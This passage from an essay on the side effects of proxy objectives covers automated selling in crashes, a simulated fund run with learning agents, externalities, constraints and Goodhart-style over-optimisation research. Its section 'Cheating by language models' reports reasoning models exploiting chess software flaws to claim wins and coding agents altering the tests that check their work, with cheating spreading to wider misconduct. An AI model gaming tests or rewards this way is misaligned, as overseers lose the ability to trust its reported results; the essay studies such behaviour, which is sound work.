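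But this type of harm is not new. Kohli notes that before the crash of October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion under formulas that sold shares as prices fell. Anyone who knows that history can foresee that shared selling rules might deepen a crash. A single firm, however, lacks the information to work out how large the effect will be.

Automated selling can make some crashes worse and others milder. Kohli replayed past crashes with automated advisers holding 10% of the market. The advisers deepened the 2020 fall by about 8.6 percentage points but made the 2008 fall about 1.5 points shallower, because in 2008 they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

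All these figures come from a preprint by one author, and there are no data yet on how such advisers trade at scale. Other investors appear in the simulation only through a formula for how far prices move, so nobody anticipates the advisers' sales and steps in to buy, or sells ahead of them. The baseline fall also varied, from 1.41% in one batch of runs to 1.95% in another, so comparisons between matched runs are more reliable than the levels. The runaway feedback in Kohli's formula contributed little, since his index worked just as well without κ when he tried to forecast large falls across 240 varied simulated economies.

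His remedies may also be harder to introduce than they look. In the simulation, spreading trades over several days reduced clients' costs, but all the advisers did it together. A firm that sold slowly while its rivals sold quickly might get worse prices for its clients.

### Learned systems in a run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested AI systems that make their own decisions by putting them in a game about a mutual fund. The fund pools investors' money and has to sell assets at a discount when people withdraw.

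The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them choose whether to leave now or stay. Leaving pays 1. To raise that 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, so the people who stay bear the cost of every departure. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives

(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ measures the health of the fund's investments. If nobody leaves, staying pays 2θ, which is better than leaving whenever θ is above 0.5. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if all the others stay, but only about 0.79 if the other 29 active investors leave. The break-even point is 20 departures, so the best choice depends on what each investor expects the rest to do. Above about 0.76, staying is better whatever the others do.

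Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of system. The first practised for 500,000 rounds using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation. The second was DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. Each language-model investor received the same instructions and decided separately.

When only one investor had a choice, both the Q-learning systems and the language models behaved efficiently, leaving when θ was below about 0.5 and staying when it was above, so testing one investor at a time would have found no fault in either. In groups of 30, the Q-learning investors all left whenever θ was below about 0.56, although between 0.5 and 0.56 they would all have earned more by staying together. The language models disagreed when θ was in the range where the best choice depended on the other investors.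 At θ = 0.55, some stayed because they expected the others to stay, while some left because they assumed the others would leave. Anand and colleagues found the reasoning on each side consistent.

A second version produced a larger failure, but it is weaker evidence for the collective view. In this version, θ was the probability that the fund paid out at all, and investors who stayed got nothing if it defaulted. The average return was the same as before, and the language models behaved almost exactly as they had. But the Q-learning investors now left in large numbers even at values of θ where staying was better regardless of what others did. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect". Each default lowers a learner's estimate of what staying is worth, so the learner stays less often and has fewer chances to correct that estimate.

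A lone learner could develop the same habit, since it would learn the same thing from a default whether or not anyone else leaves. Anand and colleagues report their lone-investor test only for the version without default, so they do not show that this failure requires more than one investor. A firm might be able to find it by testing its own system. The narrow band between 0.5 and 0.56 and the disagreement among the language models are stronger evidence of a collective failure, but both come from a game without market prices, in which every investor in a group is the same kind of system.

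### Whether varied models would prevent herding

Hall allows that a market could stay just as diverse if machines replaced every human trader, provided that firms trained their systems on different data, with different settings and for different time horizons. He thinks AI may even increase diversity at first, but his intuition is that firms will later converge on similar models.

The experiments partly support this reply. Anand and colleagues' language models disagreed despite having the same design and instructions, so using one model everywhere doesn't guarantee that everyone acts alike. In a version without default risk, small differences in what the Q-learning investors knew about θ were enough to keep them from all leaving together. But disagreement also made the language models' collective behaviour hard to predict, so it isn't always good for stability.

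There is also evidence for Hall's intuition. Kohli cites research by Ross and colleagues, which found that AI models trade more alike as they become more capable. He estimates that roughly half of the variation in a model's opinions is common to all models. By his figures, clients who rely on today's consumer chatbots have opinions as varied as those of about 2 independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise that only to about 3.5.

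Variety among providers is more useful when one of them fails. In Kohli's simulation, a burst of false bad news that reached only the dominant provider, which served 80% of clients, pushed the market down by about 1.05%. The same error at one of ten providers with equal shares of clients pushed it down by 0.19%. But ten firms with ten different models can still sell at the same time if they all set their loss limits at 15%.

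## The view that the effects are ordinary costs that designers know or could find out

On the third view, most side effects of proxy objectives come from settings that people chose and can change, such as a loss limit of 15%. People who hold this view make two independent claims. The economic claim is that a firm usually knows about the harm, or could easily find out, and lets it continue because it falls on someone else. The engineering claim is that once anyone notices that an objective has left something out, engineers can measure it and add it.

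### Costs that someone else pays

The invented grocery chain fits the economic claim well. Its system chose daily deliveries because they saved the chain £42 a week, while the supplier's lorry bill rose by £360. Suppose the chain now has to pay the £60 for each trip, so its engineers add that cost to the score. Weekly delivery then costs £109 (£49 for stock and £60 for the lorry), and daily delivery costs £427 (£7 for stock and £420 for the lorry). The system goes back to weekly deliveries. To make this change, the engineers needed only the price of a lorry trip, which the supplier would have given them, and didn't have to learn anything about how the system works.

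Economists call this internalising an externality. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, review the standard ways of doing it. One is a tax equal to the harm, such as a carbon tax. Another is bargaining, which can work when each side's rights are clear and negotiating is cheap. Here the supplier could pay the chain £100 a week to accept weekly deliveries, which would leave the chain £58 and the supplier £260 better off. If a small dairy is too afraid of losing the contract to suggest this, the waste continues even though both sides understand it.

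Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, which means that a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on everybody else. The chain's system could have perfect direct alignment and still ruin the chain's suppliers. Korinek and Balwit expect more robust engineering to help with direct alignment. Social misalignment typically comes from a conflict of interest, so they look to governance to address it, including the enforcement of existing norms on developers and operators.

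Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give historical examples of the economic claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that AI is a tool people can keep under control, like electricity or the internet. Meatpacking, mining, steamboat and aviation companies once competed by neglecting safety, because they could push the costs onto workers and customers who found safety hard to judge. They stopped competing this way when regulation made them bear those costs. Narayanan and Kapoor think something similar happened with self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

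Four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, and a crash is unusually easy to trace to the vehicle that caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport with social media, where harms are extremely hard to attribute to a product and researchers still disagree about the effects. A failed dairy is more like the social media case, because its failure has several possible causes.

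### Ignorance, error and short-term interests

If incentives explained everything, firms would rarely be surprised. Nokhiz and colleagues think firms go wrong in at least three ways, which they take from work by the sociologist Robert Merton, and they give an example of each:

- Ignorance is a lack of knowledge about the system or the people in it. A company gives its staff time slots at the water cooler to reduce queueing, and loses the casual conversations in which people share ideas and come to trust each other.
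- Error is acting on a wrong assumption. A company trains a hiring tool on its past decisions, assuming that they were fair. Amazon's recruiting tool, which turned out to be biased against women, is their real case.
- Immediacy of interests is attending to near benefits and neglecting later ones. A company raises its quarterly sales with heavy discounts, so customers learn to stockpile and wait for the next promotion.

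Only the discounting looks like a firm accepting a side effect it could foresee. The other two resulted from ignorance, although the water-cooler example still supports the claim that firms *could* find out. The staff knew what the conversations were worth to them, and Nokhiz and colleagues trace the company's ignorance to its decision to leave the staff out. *POTs* (2018), a paper on defending people against optimisation systems, argues more generally that people who suffer a harm know it intimately and can assess how serious it is better than a provider's model can. One of its examples is Uber. Studies have linked the company's activity to more congestion, more pollution and misuse of bike lanes.

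Nokhiz and colleagues admit that one scenario may fit different categories depending on an organisation's priorities. This is a serious weakness if the scheme is used to judge a real firm, because the dispute is usually about whether the firm didn't know or didn't care, and the outcome may look the same either way.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that objectives have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts do. Their example is a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200. The parties would not expect delivery if a hurricane destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas were rotten, but the contract leaves out both exceptions.

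Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can seldom write a contract covering every circumstance. Nobody can think of everything, and working out and drafting the terms costs money. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or prove to a court. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they plan to renegotiate when they know more or would rather let a judge decide. Similarly, engineers overlook circumstances, limit the effort they put into design, leave out what they can't get a system to learn, and plan to revise the objective later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

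This lets designers foresee that an objective will have gaps, but not what the gaps will be. It also shows that some gaps are business decisions. A firm that releases a routing program early and plans to fix problems as they arise has chosen to let other people discover them.

But the comparison also counts against the ordinary-cost view, because contracts have a protection that objectives lack. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the robot that knocks over a vase while moving boxes. A person hired for the same job will walk around the vase even if her contract never mentions it, because she expects that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing future work or at least feeling ashamed. Law and custom add an implied term to her contract that the robot's objective lacks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the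 objective.

If they are right, automation can remove a safeguard without anyone deciding to remove it. A human buyer might hesitate to ruin a dairy that she has dealt with for years. Nobody at the chain ever wrote that hesitation down, so nobody thinks to include it when a program takes over her job. (Kerr's insurance clerks, who learned to overpay claims, are a reminder that people don't always honour implied terms either.)

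The economics of contracts also deals with things that nobody can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Holmström and Milgrom, who explained that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their pupils' test scores, because a strong reward for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. Similarly, if a designer can measure a self-driving car's speed well but its courtesy to other drivers only badly, she may do best to reward speed less than she could.

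The other remedy they take from economics is to "sell the firm to the agent", which means rewarding a system according to the wider returns an owner would care about. For example, the score of a program that labels photographs might also rise with advertising revenue and fall with bad publicity. This covers harms that eventually cost the firm money, but not the bankruptcy of a supplier if the firm never notices it.

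### Constraints and shadow prices

The engineering claim is easiest to assess with numbers. Suppose a depot delivers 20,000 parcels a day and a routing program looks for the cheapest plan. With no limit on drivers' hours, the cheapest plan costs £2.00 a parcel and requires drivers to work 14-hour days. A manager then adds a constraint (a condition every plan must meet) that no driver may work more than ten hours a day. The cheapest plan now costs £2.10 a parcel.

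The manager now knows that the limit costs 10p a parcel, or £2,000 a day. She can try other limits too:

| Longest working day | Cost per parcel | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hours (no limit) | 200.0p | £0 |
| 12 hours | 202.5p | £500 |
| 11 hours | 205.6p | £1,125 |
| 10 hours | 210.0p | £2,000 |
| 9 hours | 215.6p | £3,125 |
| 8 hours | 222.5p | £4,500 |

These invented figures follow the formula c(H) = 2 + (14 − H)²/160, where H is the limit in hours and c(H) is the lowest possible cost per parcel in pounds. The shadow price of a limit is the rate at which the lowest cost would fall if the manager relaxed the limit slightly. Here it is −c′(H) = (14 − H)/80. At ten hours it is 5p a parcel, or £1,000 a day, for each extra hour. At 14 hours it is zero, because the limit doesn't change the plan.

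She could get the same plan with a penalty instead. If the program adds 5p to the cost of each parcel for every hour in the longest working day, it minimises c(H) + 0.05H, which is lowest at exactly ten hours. So a manager can choose either the hours or the penalty and calculate the other from it.

This answers part of the argument that an optimiser will sacrifice whatever its objective omits well. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every omitted feature falls to its lower bound, and a constraint raises that bound. The program will still push drivers to the ten-hour limit, which the manager chose.

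Nokhiz and colleagues use a constraint to correct the bias in their hiring example. American guidelines flag possible bias when one group's hiring rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30% of male applicants, it must select at least 24% of female applicants. Engineers can impose this limit if they know how many people the tool selects from each group, even if they don't know how it became biased.

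Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep changing the proxy also gives some support to the common practice of revising an objective as problems appear. But their guarantee of steady gains requires a system that does not change the world too quickly for people to react. A depot that reviews its routes every month might meet this condition, but a trading system that can do its damage in minutes probably won't. If a system might do unlimited damage for a tiny gain in score, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off at once.

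### What a constraint requires

The ten-hour limit works because somebody thought of drivers' hours and a clock can measure them. It doesn't protect anything else. If the program can also set the time allowed for each stop, it can recover some of the lost 10p by making drivers hurry, so the manager needs a second limit on pace, and perhaps a third on the weight drivers carry.

Some quantities are much harder to add to an objective than hours. To repair the water-cooler schedule, Nokhiz and colleagues give every pair of employees a cost and a benefit for their conversations. An office of 200 people has 19,900 pairs, so someone would have to estimate nearly 40,000 numbers. Even then, the repaired objective is meant to protect conversations that make the company more productive, so it leaves out the companionship and good relationships that the employees in the example also wanted for their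 own sake.

A defender can reply that nobody needs a complete list in advance, because people complain when something hurts them and engineers can then add it. This is close to the position of Narayanan and Kapoor, who agree with the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens that AI's risks are too hard to identify before deployment for purely preventive approaches to work well. They describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing but was no help in use.

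People who hold this view trust ordinary controls. Auditors assess a system before and during use, and monitoring alerts people when it departs from expected behaviour. A circuit breaker stops the system when some measure passes a safety threshold, and a fail-safe returns it to a simple rule when it malfunctions. Engineers can also restrict its access and make its actions reversible. Most of these methods come from older fields and don't require anyone to understand a learned model's internal numbers. But monitors and circuit breakers, like constraints, need a measured quantity, so they can't protect something nobody has thought to measure.

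Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical that badly specified goals would cause a catastrophe. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. This argument is convincing for a robot that steals, because its testers would easily see the fault. But a system that arranges daily deliveries to a chain's shops would pass the same kind of test. The shelves would be full and costs would be down, so the trial would look like a success and the chain would extend the system to more shops.

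Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that reinforcement learning on a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing misaligned behaviour. In 2025 they forecast that in open-ended, real-world settings such agents will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". This forecast has little bearing on stock ordering, a narrow task with a clear score, because a system can be very effective at it and still harm people whom the score ignores. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly set everyday misalignment aside in that part of the essay, and elsewhere they expect serious harm from organisations using AI to advance their own interests. Citing them as saying that ordinary side effects are small would therefore be a mistake.

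### Firms that would rather not know

The claim that a firm could find out about a harm has little practical value if the firm has a reason not to look. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this motive among people who write contracts, who may keep quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal information that weakens their position. They doubt that this carries over neatly to designers and machines, which do not bargain with each other over objectives. But a retailer does bargain with its suppliers, and it has a reason not to commission a study of whether daily deliveries are bankrupting dairies. If the study found that they were, the dairies could use the findings to demand a higher price, and a court might one day ask to see them.

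Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, make a related criticism of technical fixes for unfair algorithms. Such fixes assume that the provider is trustworthy and able to act, so they are of limited use against externalities. Overdorf and colleagues want to give the people affected tools to counter a system from outside, without waiting for the provider. *POTs* develops the same proposal.

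Defenders of the economic claim can accept all of this. In their view, the incentive to stay ignorant is one more incentive that governments can change, for instance by requiring employers to count warehouse injuries and by protecting whistleblowers. But regulators can require firms to count only the harms they already suspect, so such a requirement works better for known harms that firms ignore than for harms nobody has imagined.

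### Knowing how large a harm is

Suppose everyone at the depot agrees that long days hurt drivers, and the manager wants to include that harm in the program's costs. If she values the harm at 2.5p a parcel for each hour, the program sets 12-hour days. At 5p it sets ten-hour days, and at 7.5p eight-hour days. So people who agree on what the harm is but not on its size can end up with working days that differ by four hours.

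The shadow price doesn't settle this, because it measures only what protecting the drivers costs the firm, not how much the protection helps them. Nokhiz and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask how to weigh an hour lost on a road-building project against the displacement of a household. They say their framework can reveal such conflicts but can't resolve them.

I think the best reply is that leaving drivers' hours out of the objective also sets a price for them, of zero. A manager who charges 2.5p when the true figure is 7.5p has still cut the working day from 14 hours to 12.

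Some harms can be estimated more accurately than others. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers can price car accidents because they have records of many similar ones, whereas estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no such basis and vary enormously. Drivers' fatigue is closer to the car accidents. The harm from a port closure is harder to estimate, because the grocery chain may have no example in its own data, and the loss depends on how long the closure lasts and what rival shops have in stock.

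### Where the three views disagree

Russell, Hall, and Narayanan and Kapoor could all accept that real objectives have gaps. The remaining disagreements are largely about facts:

- **Whether stronger optimisation makes things worse.** Russell's argument implies that a better optimiser will take more from whatever the objective omits. On Hall's account, the damage also depends on how many other systems are doing the same thing. An engineer who trusts constraints might expect some improvement, because a better program can find a cheaper way to keep drivers within ten hours.
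- **What designers knew in real cases.** Internal warnings that managers ignored would support the economic claim, while genuine surprise would count against it. Sometimes the design is itself evidence, as with pricing software built to share rivals' data.
- **Whether learned systems find harmful strategies that nobody wrote.** A manager can forbid 14-hour days because she can imagine them. If training regularly produces strategies that no engineer would have thought of, constraints will tend to arrive after the harm.
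- **Whether inspection or monitoring would reveal the harm.** The ordinary-cost view depends on somebody being able to notice the harm in time to act. If Hall is right, a firm could inspect its own system thoroughly and still miss a danger that comes from its resemblance to other firms' systems.

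## Does stronger optimisation make the side effects worse?

Suppose the grocery chain's ordering program searches for one minute and finds a plan that saves the chain £900 a day but costs its suppliers £300. Given ten minutes, it finds a plan that saves £1,000 but costs the suppliers £1,500. The score has improved, but if the directors care about their suppliers' money as much as their own, a gain of £600 a day has become a loss of £500. Researchers call it over-optimisation when a system keeps improving a proxy past the point where the true goal starts to get worse.

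Russell's argument implies that better optimisers will tend to cause worse side effects. The evidence is more mixed, partly because a "stronger" optimiser may compare more plans, train for longer or know more about the world, and these don't all have the same effect. Most of the experiments used language models or small simulated worlds. They also reduced the true goal to a single number, so they can reveal a side effect only if that number includes whatever is harmed.

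### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identified can each occur in stock ordering:

- Regressional failure: choosing the highest score also favours lucky errors in the score. A chain tries 50 ordering rules on last month's sales and keeps the winner, which owes part of its lead to mild weather.
- Extremal failure: a relationship that held in ordinary conditions breaks down at extreme values. Shops with less stock have usually wasted less food, but a shop with half a day's stock runs out whenever a lorry is late.
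- Causal failure: acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal. Large orders have usually gone with high sales because managers order more when they expect demand, so a program that enlarges orders to raise sales just fills the warehouse.
- Adversarial failure: other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. The program favours suppliers who promise quick delivery, so suppliers promise dates they can't meet.

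Regressional failure is the mildest kind, though it is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Suppose the true savings of different plans and the errors in their scores are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and the same spread. On average, half of any apparent saving is then error. A plan that seems to save £10,000 will save £5,000 on average, and one that seems to save £20,000 will save £10,000. Searching harder for high-scoring plans widens the gap between apparent and true savings, but the true saving still rises on average.

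Extremal failure can turn improvement into harm. Sometimes the designers' model was too simple, and the terms it left out were too small to notice until the system encountered new conditions. In other cases, the relationships between variables change under those conditions. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, whose relationship to height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. A retailer with data only from well-stocked shops could make either mistake.

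Causal failure can happen without ignorance. Someone who uses a correct model of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many in one area that the windmills slow the wind. Adversarial failure depends a lot on how other people respond, so a simple rule that suppliers can exploit may do more damage than a powerful optimiser that they can't.

### An experiment with a stand-in for human judgement

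Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model optimises that score. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so these OpenAI researchers used a large reward model in their place:

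1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (internal numbers) compared pairs of answers and marked the better one. Its verdicts counted as the truth.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those verdicts. These were the proxies.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, then scored the results with the gold model.

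The simplest form of optimisation Gao and colleagues used was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation. They measured the effect by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

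The gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's flaws catch up. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Distance, d | True reward, R |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = 5, so true reward peaks there. By d = 10 all the benefit has gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than they were before any optimisation. (These values are chosen for easy arithmetic. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2.)

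The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so someone watching only that score would see steady progress both before and after the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. Predicting the results in advance is better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve to them afterwards. They attribute the downturn mainly to extremal failure. For instance, if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, however long they get.

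Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model didn't over-optimise more, although they tried only two sizes. When they replaced a model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Increasing the size of the *proxy* lowered β, which delays the peak and raises it. So a firm that invests in a better measure may be able to optimise harder without doing damage.

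Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but with a different formula, d(α − β log d), and over much larger distances. The same value of d therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

Later work found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They proposed a new scaling law that explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

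The original experiment and the one by Aouad and colleagues both used a gold model's scores as the "truth". Harm that the gold model did not measure could not appear in the curve, so these experiments cannot show what happens to something that nobody scores, such as a supplier's solvency.

### Cases where the true reward did not fall

Over-optimisation was much less common in a broader test. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) collected 30,400 results from small simulated worlds, such as grids that a system must cross to reach a goal. In each world they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, some much closer to the true reward than others. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

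That figure depends on how many poor proxies Karwowski and colleagues included, and real designers don't choose proxies at random, so it isn't an estimate of how often commercial systems fail. Even where the true reward didn't fall, the system may not have reached the best outcome, because the reward may have levelled off well below its maximum.

They explain the falls geometrically, which a walk in a fenced field can illustrate. A walker wants to get as far north as possible but follows a compass that points east-north-east. Each step takes her a little further north until she meets a fence running from north-west to south-east. Following the fence south-east still takes her further in the compass's direction, but it also takes her back south. If the compass had pointed north-north-east, she would have followed the fence north-west instead and kept getting further north.

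While a system has slack, such as unspent budget or empty warehouse space, optimising a rough proxy can improve nearly everything. Once the slack runs out, the system can raise its score only by trading one thing for another, and a poor proxy may lead it to make the wrong trade. In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, people who began with unused budget likewise gained at first and then lost.

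Karwowski and colleagues prove that designers can avoid a fall in the true reward by stopping early, if they know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. They must stop once the proxy gains too little for each further change in the system's behaviour, and they must stop sooner if the proxy might be less accurate. In the ordering example, the last nine minutes of search added only £100 to a saving of £900, which would be a reason for suspicion if the plan had changed a lot in that time.

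The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also reduced reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of world. A firm would have to accept that loss without knowing whether the rule had avoided any harm. If the firm underestimated the angle, it would also lose the guarantee.

### How large the rare errors are

Suppose an ordering program tests its plans in a simulator, and one plan in 1,000 triggers a bug that credits it with an enormous false saving. The program will pick such a plan whenever it is among those compared. The chance of that is 1% if the program compares 10 plans, 63% if it compares 1,000, and above 99.99% if it compares 10,000.

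If the bug affects good and bad plans equally, a long search ends with a plan no better on average than one picked at random. The outcome is worse if the largest errors favour bad plans. For instance, a simulator in which suppliers always deliver overrates the plans that strain suppliers most, so a longer search is more likely to find a ruinous one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the general problem by writing the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. The result depends heavily on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how likely very large errors are. Errors many times the usual size almost never occur under a normal distribution, which has a light tail, but are much more common under a power law, which has a heavy tail.

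For most of their results, El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring options fades extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal eventually stops improving but doesn't get worse, which they call a weak Goodhart effect. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the effect is strong, meaning that higher scores among the top options go with worse results.

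They also give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. Even a measure that has a 0.9 correlation with the goal would justify keeping only about the top half of the options. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

When they drop the assumption of independence, they find a case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The error in this case averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse outcomes. Measuring the error's average or typical size would therefore not reveal the danger.

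Heavier tails aren't always worse, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the goal and the error to depend on each other. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the measure keeps raising the goal even as the correlation disappears, an outcome they call benign. They also construct a case with an exponentially distributed goal and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Here the goal falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. In one version, doubling an already high threshold for the measure cuts the expected goal to a quarter, while with a lighter tail it cuts it to an eighth. This result holds for one particular form of dependence, but it shows that the error's tail alone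 doesn't determine how much harm stronger optimisation does.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from this work that nobody can write the true goal of a general-purpose AI as a formula, so nobody can know the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. They consider the strong Goodhart effect a plausible default and argue for a principled limit on optimisation.

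This argument is an interpretation of the theorems, which cover only particular distributions. It is also weaker for narrow systems. A retailer can try a sample of plans in a few shops and check the simulator's scores against the results for large errors. But if the score for one plan in 1,000 is badly wrong, a random sample of 20 plans has only a 2% chance of including one, so the trial should concentrate on the plans with the best scores.

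### Limited and extreme capability

Marklund and colleagues attribute the danger to competence. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly generated objective might rearrange the world to suit that objective, with catastrophic results.

Between the two lies Goldilocks' Law, their name for the result that a crude proxy can help a suitably constrained system. In their model, the system maximises

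λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from its starting behaviour.

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is close to zero, the system barely departs from what it did before. As λ grows, the second term matters less and the system approaches an unrestricted optimiser. The theorem assumes finitely many possible policies and outcomes. It also requires that some of the starting policies that appear equally good actually differ in value, because otherwise a small hint about the goal could not lead to any improvement.

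At the other extreme, their theorem implies that a safe objective needs an enormous amount of information. They suggest that describing one complete outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to cover perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, because the agent probably can't reach any given one.

That conclusion holds only if the objective is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes, and if the outcomes a system can bring about are unrelated to the ones people want. Most ordering software fits these conditions poorly, because engineers choose what the program controls, partly to keep the worst outcomes out of reach. The theorem also doesn't cover systems whose objective is revised as problems appear. It becomes more relevant if a chain replaces its program with an AI agent that can rewrite code, negotiate contracts and change its own tests.

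Capability here means knowing the consequences of one's actions, which isn't the same as having more parameters. Gao and colleagues' finding about model size therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Cheating by language models

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once models could actively manipulate the proxy, which they thought the models in their experiment were too weak to do. By 2025 some models were doing something close to this. Maier and colleagues cite tests in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were told to beat a chess program. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win within the rules, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. Marklund and colleagues point to reports of coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work.

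Cheating also makes capability harder to measure, because test results are themselves a proxy for ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working hours, that a model can complete half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating.

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic found that learning to cheat on coding tests led a model to behave badly in other ways too. The cheating was reward hacking, but the wider misconduct was a side effect on the model itself. The coding score measured whether programs passed their tests, not how the model behaved elsewhere.

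These results show that capable models exploit weaknesses that their designers left open. They cast doubt on the hope that a model will understand the purpose of a task and so leave the loopholes alone. They don't establish a steady relationship between capability and harm, since a stronger chess player, for example, would have less need to cheat.

### What carries over to ordering and trading

Regressional failure carries over most directly. A trading firm that tests many strategies on past prices and keeps the best is doing best-of-n selection. Suppose every strategy's true return is zero, but luck typically shifts the measured return by 10 percentage points. The best of 10 strategies will then appear to earn about 15%, and the best of 1,000 about 32%. This error alone harms nobody outside the firm, but it could if the firm borrowed heavily because it expected to earn 32%.

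Heavy tails are a particular concern in finance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that trades move the market they were meant to exploit, and cite work suggesting that influential algorithms often bring unstable, heavy-tailed swings. They also argue that testing an algorithm on fixed past data is inadequate, because the data can't react to it. An ordering program tested on last year's deliveries has the same problem, because suppliers were not yet responding to its orders.

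The numerical results from language models don't carry over to other kinds of system, so a pricing or routing program probably won't follow Gao and colleagues' curve with the same α and β. A routing program that can only choose routes can't edit its own test, and a narrow forecasting model that learns to cheat has no other behaviour for the cheating to spread to. Both risks return if a firm uses an agent built on a language model instead.

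Ordering software has a practical advantage over a chatbot in that its designers can often see a whole plan before anyone carries it out. The grocery chain could save the plans its program finds after one minute, ten minutes and an hour, then count the lorry trips in each. If the cost to suppliers rises from £300 to £1,500 while the chain's saving grows by £100, the engineers can use the one-minute plan.

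## Trading systems: what went wrong and what their designers knew

Unlike the grocery chain, a trading firm usually can't inspect a whole plan in advance, because what its program does next depends on how other traders respond. The four market accidents described here happened between 1987 and 2012. They involved fixed formulas, statistical models and ordinary software, but no modern learned models, so they are better evidence about proxies and crowded markets than about AI.

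### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

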